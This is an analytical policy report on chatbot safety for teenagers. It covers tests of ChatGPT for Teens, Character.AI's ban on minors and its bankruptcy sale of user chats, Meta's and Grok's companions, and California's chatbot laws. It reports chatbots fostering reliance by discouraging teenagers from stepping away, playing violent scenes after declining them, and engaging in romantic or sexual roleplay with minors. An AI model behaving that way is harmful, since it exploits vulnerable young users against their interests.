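According to Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, OpenAI said its own larger dataset showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. That could be true without contradicting the test, because the number would also rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT when school started, or if it gave more referrals to people who did not need them. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the share of conversations needing a hotline in which ChatGPT offered one.

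Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as asking whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. Common Sense Media had criticised ChatGPT a year earlier for ending replies with questions, and OpenAI may have overcorrected by removing useful questions along with those that merely prolonged the chat.

ChatGPT still invited users to keep talking. It told a tester who was describing signs of psychosis, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, the app asked the tester to rate it on the App Store. Probably nobody at OpenAI intended that, but a company that puts safety ahead of growth could turn off rating requests in such conversations.

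Replies became about half as long, which should help a teenager in distress. But their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to nearly tenth grade on the matched prompts, partly because of clinical vocabulary. ChatGPT's answers to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds were much the same.

### Alerts to parents

The institute tested alerts in two ways. In the first, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played four invented teenagers with suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from the start. No parent account received an alert.

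OpenAI replied that linked accounts need about three hours before alerts work, so most of the testing may have finished too early. The institute found that some accounts had passed the three-hour mark and others had not, but it did not publish how many. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said that several accounts produced no alerts even after three hours, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

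The second test used accounts on which testers worked through hundreds of prompts over several weeks. These accounts produced four alerts. Of the two before the launch, one arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. The two after the launch both arrived within an hour of testing on the subject, which met OpenAI's target. Four alerts are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with the system having become faster.

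The institute concluded that alerts depend on a long history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one message is. The evidence for this is weak, because OpenAI's three-hour delay could also explain why established accounts produced alerts and new ones did not. By the institute's dates, the suicide alert came on 28 August, three days after the second round of tests began. The eating disorder alert came on 11 September, one day after OpenAI switched on that kind of alert.

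Alerts were rare. The account used after the launch was sent 251 prompts that called for a crisis resource, and only two led to an alert. That ratio exaggerates the failure, because many of the prompts concerned conditions that alerts do not cover, and OpenAI may avoid sending a parent the same warning repeatedly. But a parent who missed the first email got no second one, and neither alert included the time of the conversation.

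A missing alert is not always a mistake. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and a careful reviewer might hesitate to contact him. OpenAI could publish how it handles such cases without revealing anything about a particular child.

The test prompted OpenAI to add the three-hour delay to a help page for families. Parents who link accounts during a crisis need to know about it. Repeating the first test with accounts linked for a full day would be easy and would settle most of the dispute.

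### Breaks, homework and quiet hours

In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, testers saw two break reminders. Both appeared in single conversations of more than 150 messages, which take about an hour and a half. Testers saw no reminders in three-hour sessions of nearly 400 prompts spread over several chats.

ChatGPT apparently bases its reminders on the length of each chat instead of the total time a teenager spends in the app. Someone who moves from homework to a personal problem and then to a game may open a new chat each time and never see a reminder. Counting time across chats would be a simple way to fix this, though the reminder might not achieve much, since few gamblers stopped when they saw a similar message.

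Study Hours work by adding "@study" to the start of each message. Teenagers can delete it, once per chat, and when testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. Even in Study Mode, a button labelled "Show me the answer" appeared in 43% of replies on a 13-year-old's account with Study Hours on, and in 90% on a 17-year-old's account.

The homework reminder appeared in 91% of tests with Study Mode off. ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 tests, up from about 80% before the launch, even though the feature was supposed to discourage shortcuts.

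OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately left a way out of Study Hours and chose a flexible design after consulting education experts and teenagers. This is consistent with its announcement, which said only that Study Mode would be on "by default". Defaults can strongly affect behavior, as Instagram's experiment with hidden likes showed, and teenagers may take the shortcut less often if they have to choose it. The testers were looking for ways out, so they could not measure how many ordinary students stay in Study Mode, a figure that OpenAI has.

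Quiet Hours are much firmer, because ChatGPT shuts down for the period a parent has chosen and a teenager can't dismiss the message. But a teenager can get around them by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI has not said this loophole is deliberate, and it could close it by using the parent's time zone.

### Teenagers who register as adults

To test age prediction, the institute registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. Testers then behaved like young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about middle school, locker combinations and needing a lift from their parents. Some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their stated age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to teen mode.

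OpenAI answered that the software combines several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, so a seven-day test was too short. OpenAI has good reason not to rely on a single statement, since an adult might be joking, writing fiction or asking on behalf of a child. If the software flagged everyone who mentioned being 13, many adults would have to send a selfie to get full access back.

The company also said that users get some extra protection while it decides, though less than in the teen mode, but the testers saw no sign of this. Two weeks is a long time for a teenager in trouble. The delay also fits poorly with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer experience when in doubt, since there is surely doubt about an account whose user repeatedly claims to be 13. A chatbot that mentions a child's age could also mislead parents into thinking the teen protections are on.

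A longer test would show whether the software works at all, but not its error rates, which matter more than results from a handful of test accounts. OpenAI could estimate those rates by comparing the software's guesses with ages it has verified.

### What worked, and what still sounded like a friend

ChatGPT refused every request for explicit romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after the launch. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm, ways to hide it or plans for restricting food. The clinicians judged much of what it said in a crisis sound, and in some areas better than before. In one conversation about an eating disorder, it recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the tester to speak to her mother and see a doctor. Its advice on friendships, family conflict, coming out and puberty was mostly suitable for the user's age. The free accounts of 13-year-olds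 showed no advertisements.

These are important successes, particularly given what the Raine family alleges. However, the refusals of sexual roleplay predate the teen mode, so they can't be credited to it.

ChatGPT handled violent roleplay less consistently. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibit first-person violent roleplay with under-18s, even when it is not graphic, but ChatGPT sometimes said it would not play a scene and then played it. It also refused openly romantic requests but answered some questions as if it were the user's partner.

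The promise not to imply feelings made little visible difference. The institute tested 168 prompts about friendship and similar subjects on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most answers were nearly the same before and after the launch. ChatGPT said its favourite colour was probably deep blue and that it was "especially into" solving puzzles with people. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

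Claiming a favourite colour is probably harmless, and a chatbot that constantly denied having preferences would tire some users. The last reply is more worrying. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described a risky relationship with another person, but rarely did so when the relationship was with ChatGPT. In the second case, the company's interest in continued use is most likely to differ from the teenager's interest.

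### How other chatbots compare

The October test covered only ChatGPT. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), which Common Sense Media produced with psychiatrists at Stanford, had compared four chatbots the previous November. Testers presented 13 mental health conditions in single messages and in long conversations where the signs emerged gradually.

| Chatbot | Account | Main result |
|---|---|---|
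| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adult, since Anthropic bars under-18s | Best at connecting scattered signs and staying focused |
| GPT-5 | Teen, with parental controls | Strong on explicit messages about suicide, much weaker in long conversations |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Teen, with supervision | Useful links, but struggled with psychosis |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | Teen | Worst overall, easily distracted, sometimes gave no crisis resources |

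All four chatbots handled explicit messages about suicide much better than earlier versions, but became less safe as conversations grew longer. Common Sense Media found no evidence that OpenAI's October 2025 update had improved ChatGPT's handling of other mental health conditions, apart from more frequent advice to talk to an adult. OpenAI's own tests, however, had shown a large improvement on psychosis and mania. The two results may differ because OpenAI scored replies against its own standards, while the psychiatrists wanted the chatbot to recognise the condition and urge immediate help.

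Common Sense Media published no scores showing how far apart the chatbots were, so the ranking is less precise than it looks. It also did not test parental alerts, which were among ChatGPT's main advantages on paper. All the models tested are now old, so the ranking is a poor guide to the current versions.

Still, the best performer, Claude, had no teen mode. This suggests that the underlying model's quality can matter more than teen settings, though settings are easier to show to parents. The result does not make Claude the safest choice for a 15-year-old, who would have to lie about their age to use it and whose parents would get no alerts.

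Common Sense Media judged all four chatbots an unacceptable risk for teenagers seeking mental health support. That may be the right advice for families, but when every company gets the same failing rating, none gets much credit for doing better than its rivals. Publishing each chatbot's scores on the same conversations, and repeating the test after major updates, would give the companies more reason to compete.

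## Companion chatbots for minors at Character.AI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and tried to make it safer for them. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters, which was the main thing the service offered. Less than a year later, the company was bankrupt. The ban may not have been the cause, since Character.AI was losing money long before it and revenue peaked after it.

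### From the first lawsuit to the ban

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) links his death to a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and several other families followed. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) alleged that Character.AI had intentionally designed its chatbots to hook children, with humanlike mannerisms, constant validation and a detailed memory of what each child had told them.

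Character.AI responded in December 2024 by revising its terms of service and improving its detection of content that broke its rules. Neither these changes nor its reminder after an hour of chat prevented minors from continuing to talk.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company described its approach as in many respects "more conservative than our peers". This was mostly fair, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI were all open to teenagers at the time, although Anthropic already barred under-18s from Claude.

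After the ban, minors could still create characters and reread old chats, which is why JD Supra's *Social Links* called it a "partial ban". According to Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI, they also kept access to Stories, a more structured format. Letting teenagers reread old chats may have softened the loss for those who had become attached to a character, but it also gave them a reason to keep coming back.

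State officials later counted 2.1 million accounts registered to minors among more than 21 million in the United States, which supports the original estimate that the ban affected about a tenth of users. The count doesn't include teenagers who gave a false age.

Character.AI planned to use behaviour and identity documents to identify those teenagers. The ban could protect only the ones the company identified, and weak age checks have undermined Australia's social media ban. Outsiders could easily test Character.AI's checks by posing as young teenagers on adult accounts, as testers did with ChatGPT.

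Before the ban, Character.AI temporarily limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit. The company later told a court that its active users averaged about two hours a day on the service, so the initial limit would hardly have affected a teenager with average habits.

In January 2026 Character.AI settled several of the families' lawsuits for an undisclosed amount, according to *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026). The families avoided a long trial, but the public lost a chance to see the company's internal files. The settlements also ended lawsuits by some of the people best placed to punish Character.AI if it quietly readmitted minors. State lawsuits and investigations kept some of the pressure on the company.

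### What the ban cost

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a sworn declaration the next day. The computing costs below come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which summarises 404 Media's report on that declaration. The revenue figures come from Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026).

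| Period | Average monthly computing cost | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million from subscriptions in January |
| 2025 | $10 million | $0.5 million from advertising in July, plus subscriptions |
| January to August 2026 | $7 million | $5.3 million from all sources in August |

The company's monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, nine months after the ban. That would have covered only about half of its average monthly computing costs in 2025, before salaries or legal fees. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

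Adams blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company itself said its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. That admission is believable because blaming everything on lawyers and regulators would have been more flattering to the company.

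The ban may have cost Character.AI money even though its revenue rose. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and it renegotiated its terms with a large advertising provider in March. It may have earned enough more from each remaining user to offset any revenue lost from teenagers.

The number of users is also hard to interpret. State officials cited more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), while Adams put it at about 12 million. As Rijo points out, Adams did not specify whether his figure dated from before or after the ban. If the two figures are comparable, the service lost about 8 million users, roughly four times as many as the ban was supposed to remove.

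Some of the others may have been teenagers who had registered as adults and failed an age check. Many were probably adults who disliked changes to the app. 404 Media reported that Character.AI had filled it with advertisements, added content filters and replaced several popular models with one that a user called "lobotomized". These changes came so close in time to the ban that their effects cannot be distinguished from the ban's in the company's totals.

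The ban may have saved money at first. If minors accounted for a tenth of both revenue and computing, which is a rough guess, removing them would have cost at most about $0.5 million a month in revenue but could have saved $1 million a month in computing at 2025 prices. The saving would be smaller if much of the computing went into training models, because the cost of training depends little on how many people use them.

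This makes the ban weaker evidence of commitment than the loss of a tenth of Character.AI's users suggests, because it might also have cost an uncommitted company with the same finances little. Character.AI probably gave up more in future growth, since some teenagers would have become paying adults and investors value a growing audience, but outsiders can't easily estimate how much.

### Selling the chats

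State officials quoted in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Character.AI told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". When the company filed for bankruptcy, it assured users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the policy still protected their information, but also said it wanted to sell all or substantially all of its assets.

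Character.AI argued that its policy permitted it to transfer users' data with the business, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). There is a reasonable case for the transfer, since people who have talked to a character for years may want to keep their conversations, and a new owner could not offer them without the data. But users who read the promise not to sell personal information had little reason to expect an auction.

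The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

On 14 November the company chose its opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated in Delaware the day before. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the proposed agreement neither required the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections nor limited how it could use or pass on the data. Character.AI also asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved the bid on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

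On 24 November, a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and Washington, D.C., announced their opposition to the sale. At a minimum, they wanted the court to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. The chats included discussions of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists and doctors.

The sale also covered IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. If those scores came from safety checks, a system meant to protect vulnerable people also produced a list of them. Any chatbot company that looks for signs of distress creates a similar risk, which it can reduce by deleting the results quickly, as OpenAI says it does with ChatGPT's temporary safety notes.

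Bankruptcy gave the company more reason to break its privacy promise. Refusing to transfer any data would have made the platform much harder to sell. The likely penalty also shrank, because an insolvent company may be unable to pay a large fine and has little future business to protect. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), likened bankruptcy to a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*.

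It worked out somewhat differently, partly because a bankrupt company must hold its sale in open court. The attorneys general could read the proposed terms before the auction and object to them, whereas they might have heard of a private sale only after the buyer had the data.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. Character.ai valued the bid at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that is cash. Character.ai also announced that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data. Adults' accounts and chats will move with the platform. The judge has not yet approved the sale and will hear arguments on 7 and 8 December.

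*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) notes that minors' accounts were excluded from the sale after the states objected. The objection very likely caused the exclusion. The exclusion did not ruin the auction, since the cash price rose to well over twice the opening bid and a rival offered $22.5 million.

But the exclusion may not cover everyone who wrote to the chatbots as a child. The attorneys general wanted to protect any chat a user had created as a minor, while the company's announcement mentions only the accounts of users under 18. Someone who confided in a character at 16 may now be 18, and a 14-year-old who registered as an adult may still be treated as an adult. The court could address the first problem by excluding chats based on the user's age when they were written, but this would still miss people who had lied about their age.

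The age ban may not last under Character.AI's new owner either. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but it has no record by which to judge that promise. Many of the people who ran the safety measures may not move to the new owner, because Disney, which won a separate $20 million licence to some of the technology, has said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce.

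The ban will also become more expensive to keep if the business recovers. While each user costs more than they bring in, readmitting minors would probably add to the losses. If the new owner cuts computing costs enough to make users profitable, it will have a financial reason to readmit teenagers. State laws on companion chatbots may then matter more than the previous company's promises.

### Meta's guidelines and Grok's companions

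Meta put AI characters into apps that teenagers already used. In August 2025 Reuters disclosed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. Attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions then wrote to several AI companies, singling out Meta for letting its chatbots "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. PPC Land reported that Meta had allowed this with children as young as eight.

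Meta's document is stronger evidence about the company's choices than most outside tests can provide, because it recorded romantic roleplay with children as acceptable, whereas the clingy replies of some companion apps may have been accidental. The document did not show how often Meta's chatbots engaged in such roleplay, which only Meta could have counted.

Meta limited teenagers' access to its AI characters after the leak, the letter from the attorneys general, an investigation in Texas and a demand from the Brazilian authorities that it remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas within 72 hours. Any company might have done the same under that pressure. Meta also earns most of its money from advertising on its social networks, so the limits cost it much less than a similar step would cost a company that sells only companions. The limits could still protect many children if Meta's age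 checks work.

Elon Musk's xAI offered companions inside its chatbot, Grok. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok in January on accounts representing teenagers, using the mobile app, the website and Grok's public account on the social network X. Grok did not effectively identify teenagers, so they could easily reach the full adult product, including companions that engaged in explicit erotic roleplay with game-like mechanics.

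Grok produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas even in its "Kids Mode". It also reinforced users' delusions and failed to respond properly to signs of serious mental illness. Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney called Grok "among the worst we've seen".

Kids Mode is a clearer case of symbolic adoption than a weak break reminder is. Parents can tell roughly what a reminder does, but they will reasonably assume that turning on a setting called Kids Mode makes the chatbot suitable for a child. Common Sense Media gave no failure rates in its announcement, so it is unclear whether Kids Mode failed in one conversation out of three or one out of thirty. The test is also nearly a year old, and xAI may have fixed some of the problems.

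Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chat for only about two months when testers found that teenagers could use Grok's companions. But the two companies faced different pressures. Families had sued Character.AI over their children's deaths, and companions were most of its business. xAI might also have barred minors if it had faced the same lawsuits.

### Where teenagers go next

A ban by one company helps less if teenagers replace its chatbot with another. Suppose that a share *d* of them take up a new companion, which does *m* times as much harm as the old one. Leaving aside any harm from the sudden cut-off, the ban reduces harm overall only while

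*d* × *m* < 1.

If half of the teenagers switch to a service that is just as harmful, the ban cuts the total harm by half, but if that service is twice as harmful, the total harm stays the same.

The Grok test suggests that *m* could be well above 1 for some teenagers, but it could be well below 1 for those who moved to ChatGPT, which refused every request for sexual roleplay in Common Sense Media's tests. Others may have spent the time with friends or sleeping. What they did next probably depended largely on what they wanted from Character.AI. Many services offer interactive stories, but a teenager attached to a particular character may not want a substitute.

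Australia's social media ban is only a loose guide to whether teenagers who lose access to one companion chatbot will switch to another. Children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly in the ban's first three months, so teenagers do not automatically replace one kind of app with another. But two companion chatbots are much more alike than Instagram and a chatbot, and switching from one companion chatbot to another takes a few minutes.

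A company is responsible for what its own product does to children, even if they could switch to another service. The possibility of switching is a better argument for rules that cover every companion service, which would leave teenagers with fewer alternatives, than for a company to do nothing.

Researchers could measure how many teenagers switched to other chatbots by comparing users on either side of the age limit. On 25 November 2025, users a month short of 18 lost open-ended chat and users a month past 18 kept it, but the two groups should otherwise have been very similar. If the younger group's use of other chatbots then rose more than the older group's, the ban probably caused the difference. Asking both groups about sleep, loneliness and time with friends would also help show whether the ban helped the younger group.

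This comparison would reveal little about 13-year-olds, who may be more vulnerable and less able to get around an age check. It would also work poorly if many 17-year-olds had registered as adults. Character.AI could have learned more by shortening the daily limit earlier for a randomly chosen group of minors than for the rest during the month before the ban.

The company's records would be useful for such a study, but deleting minors' data is the surest way to keep it from a future buyer. To serve both aims, the court could have the company publish daily totals of use by age before it deletes anything. The totals would not include any conversations, and researchers could compare them with surveys of what teenagers did next.

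## When regulators stepped in on AI chatbots

On 13 October 2025, 16 days before Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots. The law required much less than Character.AI went on to do. If a company knew that a user was a minor, it had to remind that user every three hours to take a break. Economists have a model of why companies often do more than the law requires while lawmakers are watching them.

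### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, quote an official of the American appliance makers' association who thought "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". Their model of pollution has three stages. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes money and effort. If they do, the companies lobby against them, and the strength of the law depends on how much each side spends. Finally, the companies make and sell their products under whatever rules apply.

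Companies anticipate a campaign for regulation when they choose their voluntary measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would give families protection worth $100 million and that campaigning for it would cost them $30 million. Without voluntary measures, they would gain $70 million by campaigning. Companies have to offer more than that to prevent a campaign, because in the model voluntary measures weaken a later law by less than they add, which raises the total protection a campaign would win. If every $8 million of voluntary measures raises that total by $1 million, companies have to offer $80 million. A campaign would then bring total protection to $110 million, or $80 million after costs, so families would gain nothing by campaigning.

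The model predicts that companies will do more as a law becomes more likely, but only up to a point. Voluntary measures prevent laws only when campaigning is neither too expensive nor too cheap. If campaigning cost families more than the law was worth, companies could safely do nothing. If it cost only $5 million, companies would need voluntary measures worth about $109 million to prevent the law. That is more than the law itself would have brought, so they might prefer to risk the law.

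Maxwell and colleagues conclude that both sides gain when this happens. In the example, families get $80 million of protection instead of a net $70 million, and companies avoid a stricter law and the cost of fighting it. This result depends on one side's lobbying having little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Lobbying already makes laws weaker than is ideal for society, and voluntary measures may clean up even less. But after lobbying costs, both sides still do better in the model than if they had fought over a law.

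They found some support in American pollution data. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals that were then unregulated fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and states with more conservation group members per person had lower releases. They allowed statistically for the possibility that pollution leads people to join such groups, but states with many members may also differ in other ways.

The optimistic conclusion is harder to apply to chatbots. It rests on a model in which voluntary measures are binding, as when a factory builds cleaner equipment, and consumers can see what they are getting. Many wellbeing features fail at least one of these conditions. If families believe that a company's measures are worth $80 million when they are worth $10 million, they may abandon a campaign that would have left them much better off. The measures then serve as reputational cover and benefit only the company.

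### The first inquiries and laws

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York enacted a companion chatbot law in 2025, before California did, with similar provisions on transparency and safety.

In August 2025 the attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions warned that they would hold AI companies accountable for harm to children, which they could do without waiting for new chatbot laws. Kentucky later sued Character.AI, and in 2026 a similar coalition opposed the sale of the company's user chats.

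On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed with orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, which its commissioners had approved 3-0. The FTC asked the companies how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they enforce their own age limits. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how companion chatbots affect children's mental health, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

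Outsiders need this information to judge wellbeing features. But the FTC's orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, because the agency issued them under a power meant for general studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. In October 2026 it also sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, though these concerned a different subject, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

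The timing broadly fits the model. OpenAI launched parental controls 18 days after the FTC's orders, and Character.AI announced its ban a month later. But teenagers' deaths and their parents' lawsuits pressured companies and lawmakers at the same time, so the companies might have acted even if no law had been likely.

The deaths probably also made campaigning easier, because bereaved parents could get attention that an ordinary pressure group would struggle to get. If so, the model predicts that voluntary measures would no longer be enough to prevent a law, and they did not prevent one.

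### What California required in 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as any AI system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, video game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a general chatbot such as ChatGPT could fall under the law even though OpenAI does not sell it as a companion.

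All companies covered by the law must have a published protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and show the three-hour reminder by default.

The law made this previously voluntary reminder mandatory, but set a weaker standard than some companies already met. Character.AI reminded all its users after one hour. Its active users averaged about two hours a day, so a typical teenager would not have reached three consecutive hours. The law's main benefit was to stop companies from quietly dropping the reminder for minors, as Instagram apparently did with "Take a Break".

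Even that protection had gaps. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that SB 243 does not specify how companies should identify minors, which gives companies little reason to look. The law also applies to "continuing" interactions without defining the term. Testers of ChatGPT for Teens spent three hours moving between chats without seeing a reminder, and it is unclear whether starting a new chat resets the time counted under the law.

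Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A family would probably find it hard to prove that a missing reminder injured their child, but easier to prove that a missing suicide protocol did.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the figures. These will show which companies make many referrals, but not how many people needed one and did not get it.

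Earlier drafts were stricter. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes a version that required reminding every user that the chatbot was not human. Another, from the California Legislature, describes independent audits and a ban on rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Lawmakers removed all of these before the final vote.

### From a reminder to a time limit

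Within a year, California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with a second law, SB 1119. The bill passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

Under Adam's Law, a minor can use a companion chatbot for one hour at a time and a company's chatbots for two hours a day in total. The law also requires push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

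This deals with the main weakness of ChatGPT's parental controls, which do little for teenagers whose parents never link accounts. ChatGPT for Teens, launched three weeks earlier, still relied on break reminders and on quiet hours that a parent had to set. In just over a year, safeguards had gone from a pop-up that users could dismiss, to a legally required reminder every three hours, to a time limit that a teenager can't lift alone.

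The limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who has used up two hours on one service can move to another company's. The daily total is a firmer limit than the one-hour session cap, because the law does not specify how long a break must last before a new session can begin.

Adam's Law also turns several of OpenAI's promises into legal duties. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from claiming to have feelings, expressing romantic interest, encouraging emotional reliance or flattering a child excessively. They must also try to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, which could cover the messages some companion apps send to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye.

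If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It can choose which, but it should not alert a parent if doing so might put the child in serious danger.

### Enforcement, and who escapes it

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation, or $15,000 if the violation was intentional. A company that negligently left the time limits off for 20,000 children could face a penalty of $100 million. In the earlier formula, *F* grows with the number of children affected, so a large company can't treat the penalty as a small fixed cost.

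Families can also sue, but they must show actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. In that respect, Adam's Law is weaker than the rules it replaces, which let an injured child claim at least $1,000 per violation.

The chance of detection, *p*, should rise once independent audits begin. Auditors must have no financial interest in the company, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. But the first audits of chatbots already on the market are not due until 2029, and the public will see only a summary. Adam's Law generally requires an audit every two years, though the Raine family had asked for one every quarter.

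The auditors will check whether companies have suitable policies and follow them. Responsible Care's auditors did much the same, and those audits had no measurable effect on pollution. Adam's Law improves on this by requiring auditors to describe how the company tested whether its safeguards work.

Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. Character.AI earned $5.3 million in its best month, so it would have easily qualified. The exemption spares small firms an expensive audit, but it also exempts the kind of company whose chatbots led to some of the first lawsuits.

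Companies that exclude minors also avoid most of the other duties. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that these companies must still check users' ages and publish how they do it. For apps, they will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. Without that signal, they will have to meet a standard that the attorney general is writing for social media. Under the draft standard, a user's own word does not count as proof of age. Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026 that requires age estimation.

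Adam's Law removes the three-hour break reminder when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own time limits don't start until 1 July. For those six months, it seems neither law would require companies to remind Californian minors to take a break.

### What the companies lobbied for

KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and technology industry groups fought a 2025 bill, co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, that would have set stricter rules for children's chatbots. Newsom vetoed the bill that October, the same month he signed SB 243. Common Sense Media blamed the industry in a statement titled *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*.

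OpenAI and Common Sense Media then planned rival ballot measures in California. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's went further and would have banned children from using some AI systems. Under both, the measure with more votes would prevail, so OpenAI's could have blocked the stricter one.

On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require age checks, give parents more control, and ban both child-targeted advertising and chatbots that simulate romance with children. But the merged version left out a right for families to sue, according to MEXC.

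Critics also worried that the measure would be hard to strengthen later. LAist reported that any change would need a two-thirds vote in the legislature. That requirement would make good rules harder for a company to lobby away, but chatbots change quickly and the first rules were likely to miss something. In March, a coalition that included EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure entirely, arguing that it was designed to protect the company.

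The ballot measure's backers had said they might withdraw it if lawmakers acted. They did so before the November election, and Adam's Law includes the right to sue that the merged measure had dropped. The measure may have helped by giving legislators a deadline, but it could have done more harm than good if voters had approved it instead.

By then OpenAI had changed its approach. In 2025 it had spoken favourably of efforts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and its president, Greg Brockman, had personally given tens of millions of dollars to a political group opposed to state AI laws. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that in 2026 the company instead negotiated with the bill's sponsors, sometimes heatedly. OpenAI told the sponsors that ChatGPT has no endless feed and that most teenagers use it for specific projects.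 After the bill passed, OpenAI vice-president Ann O'Leary said the company was "happy to support" it.

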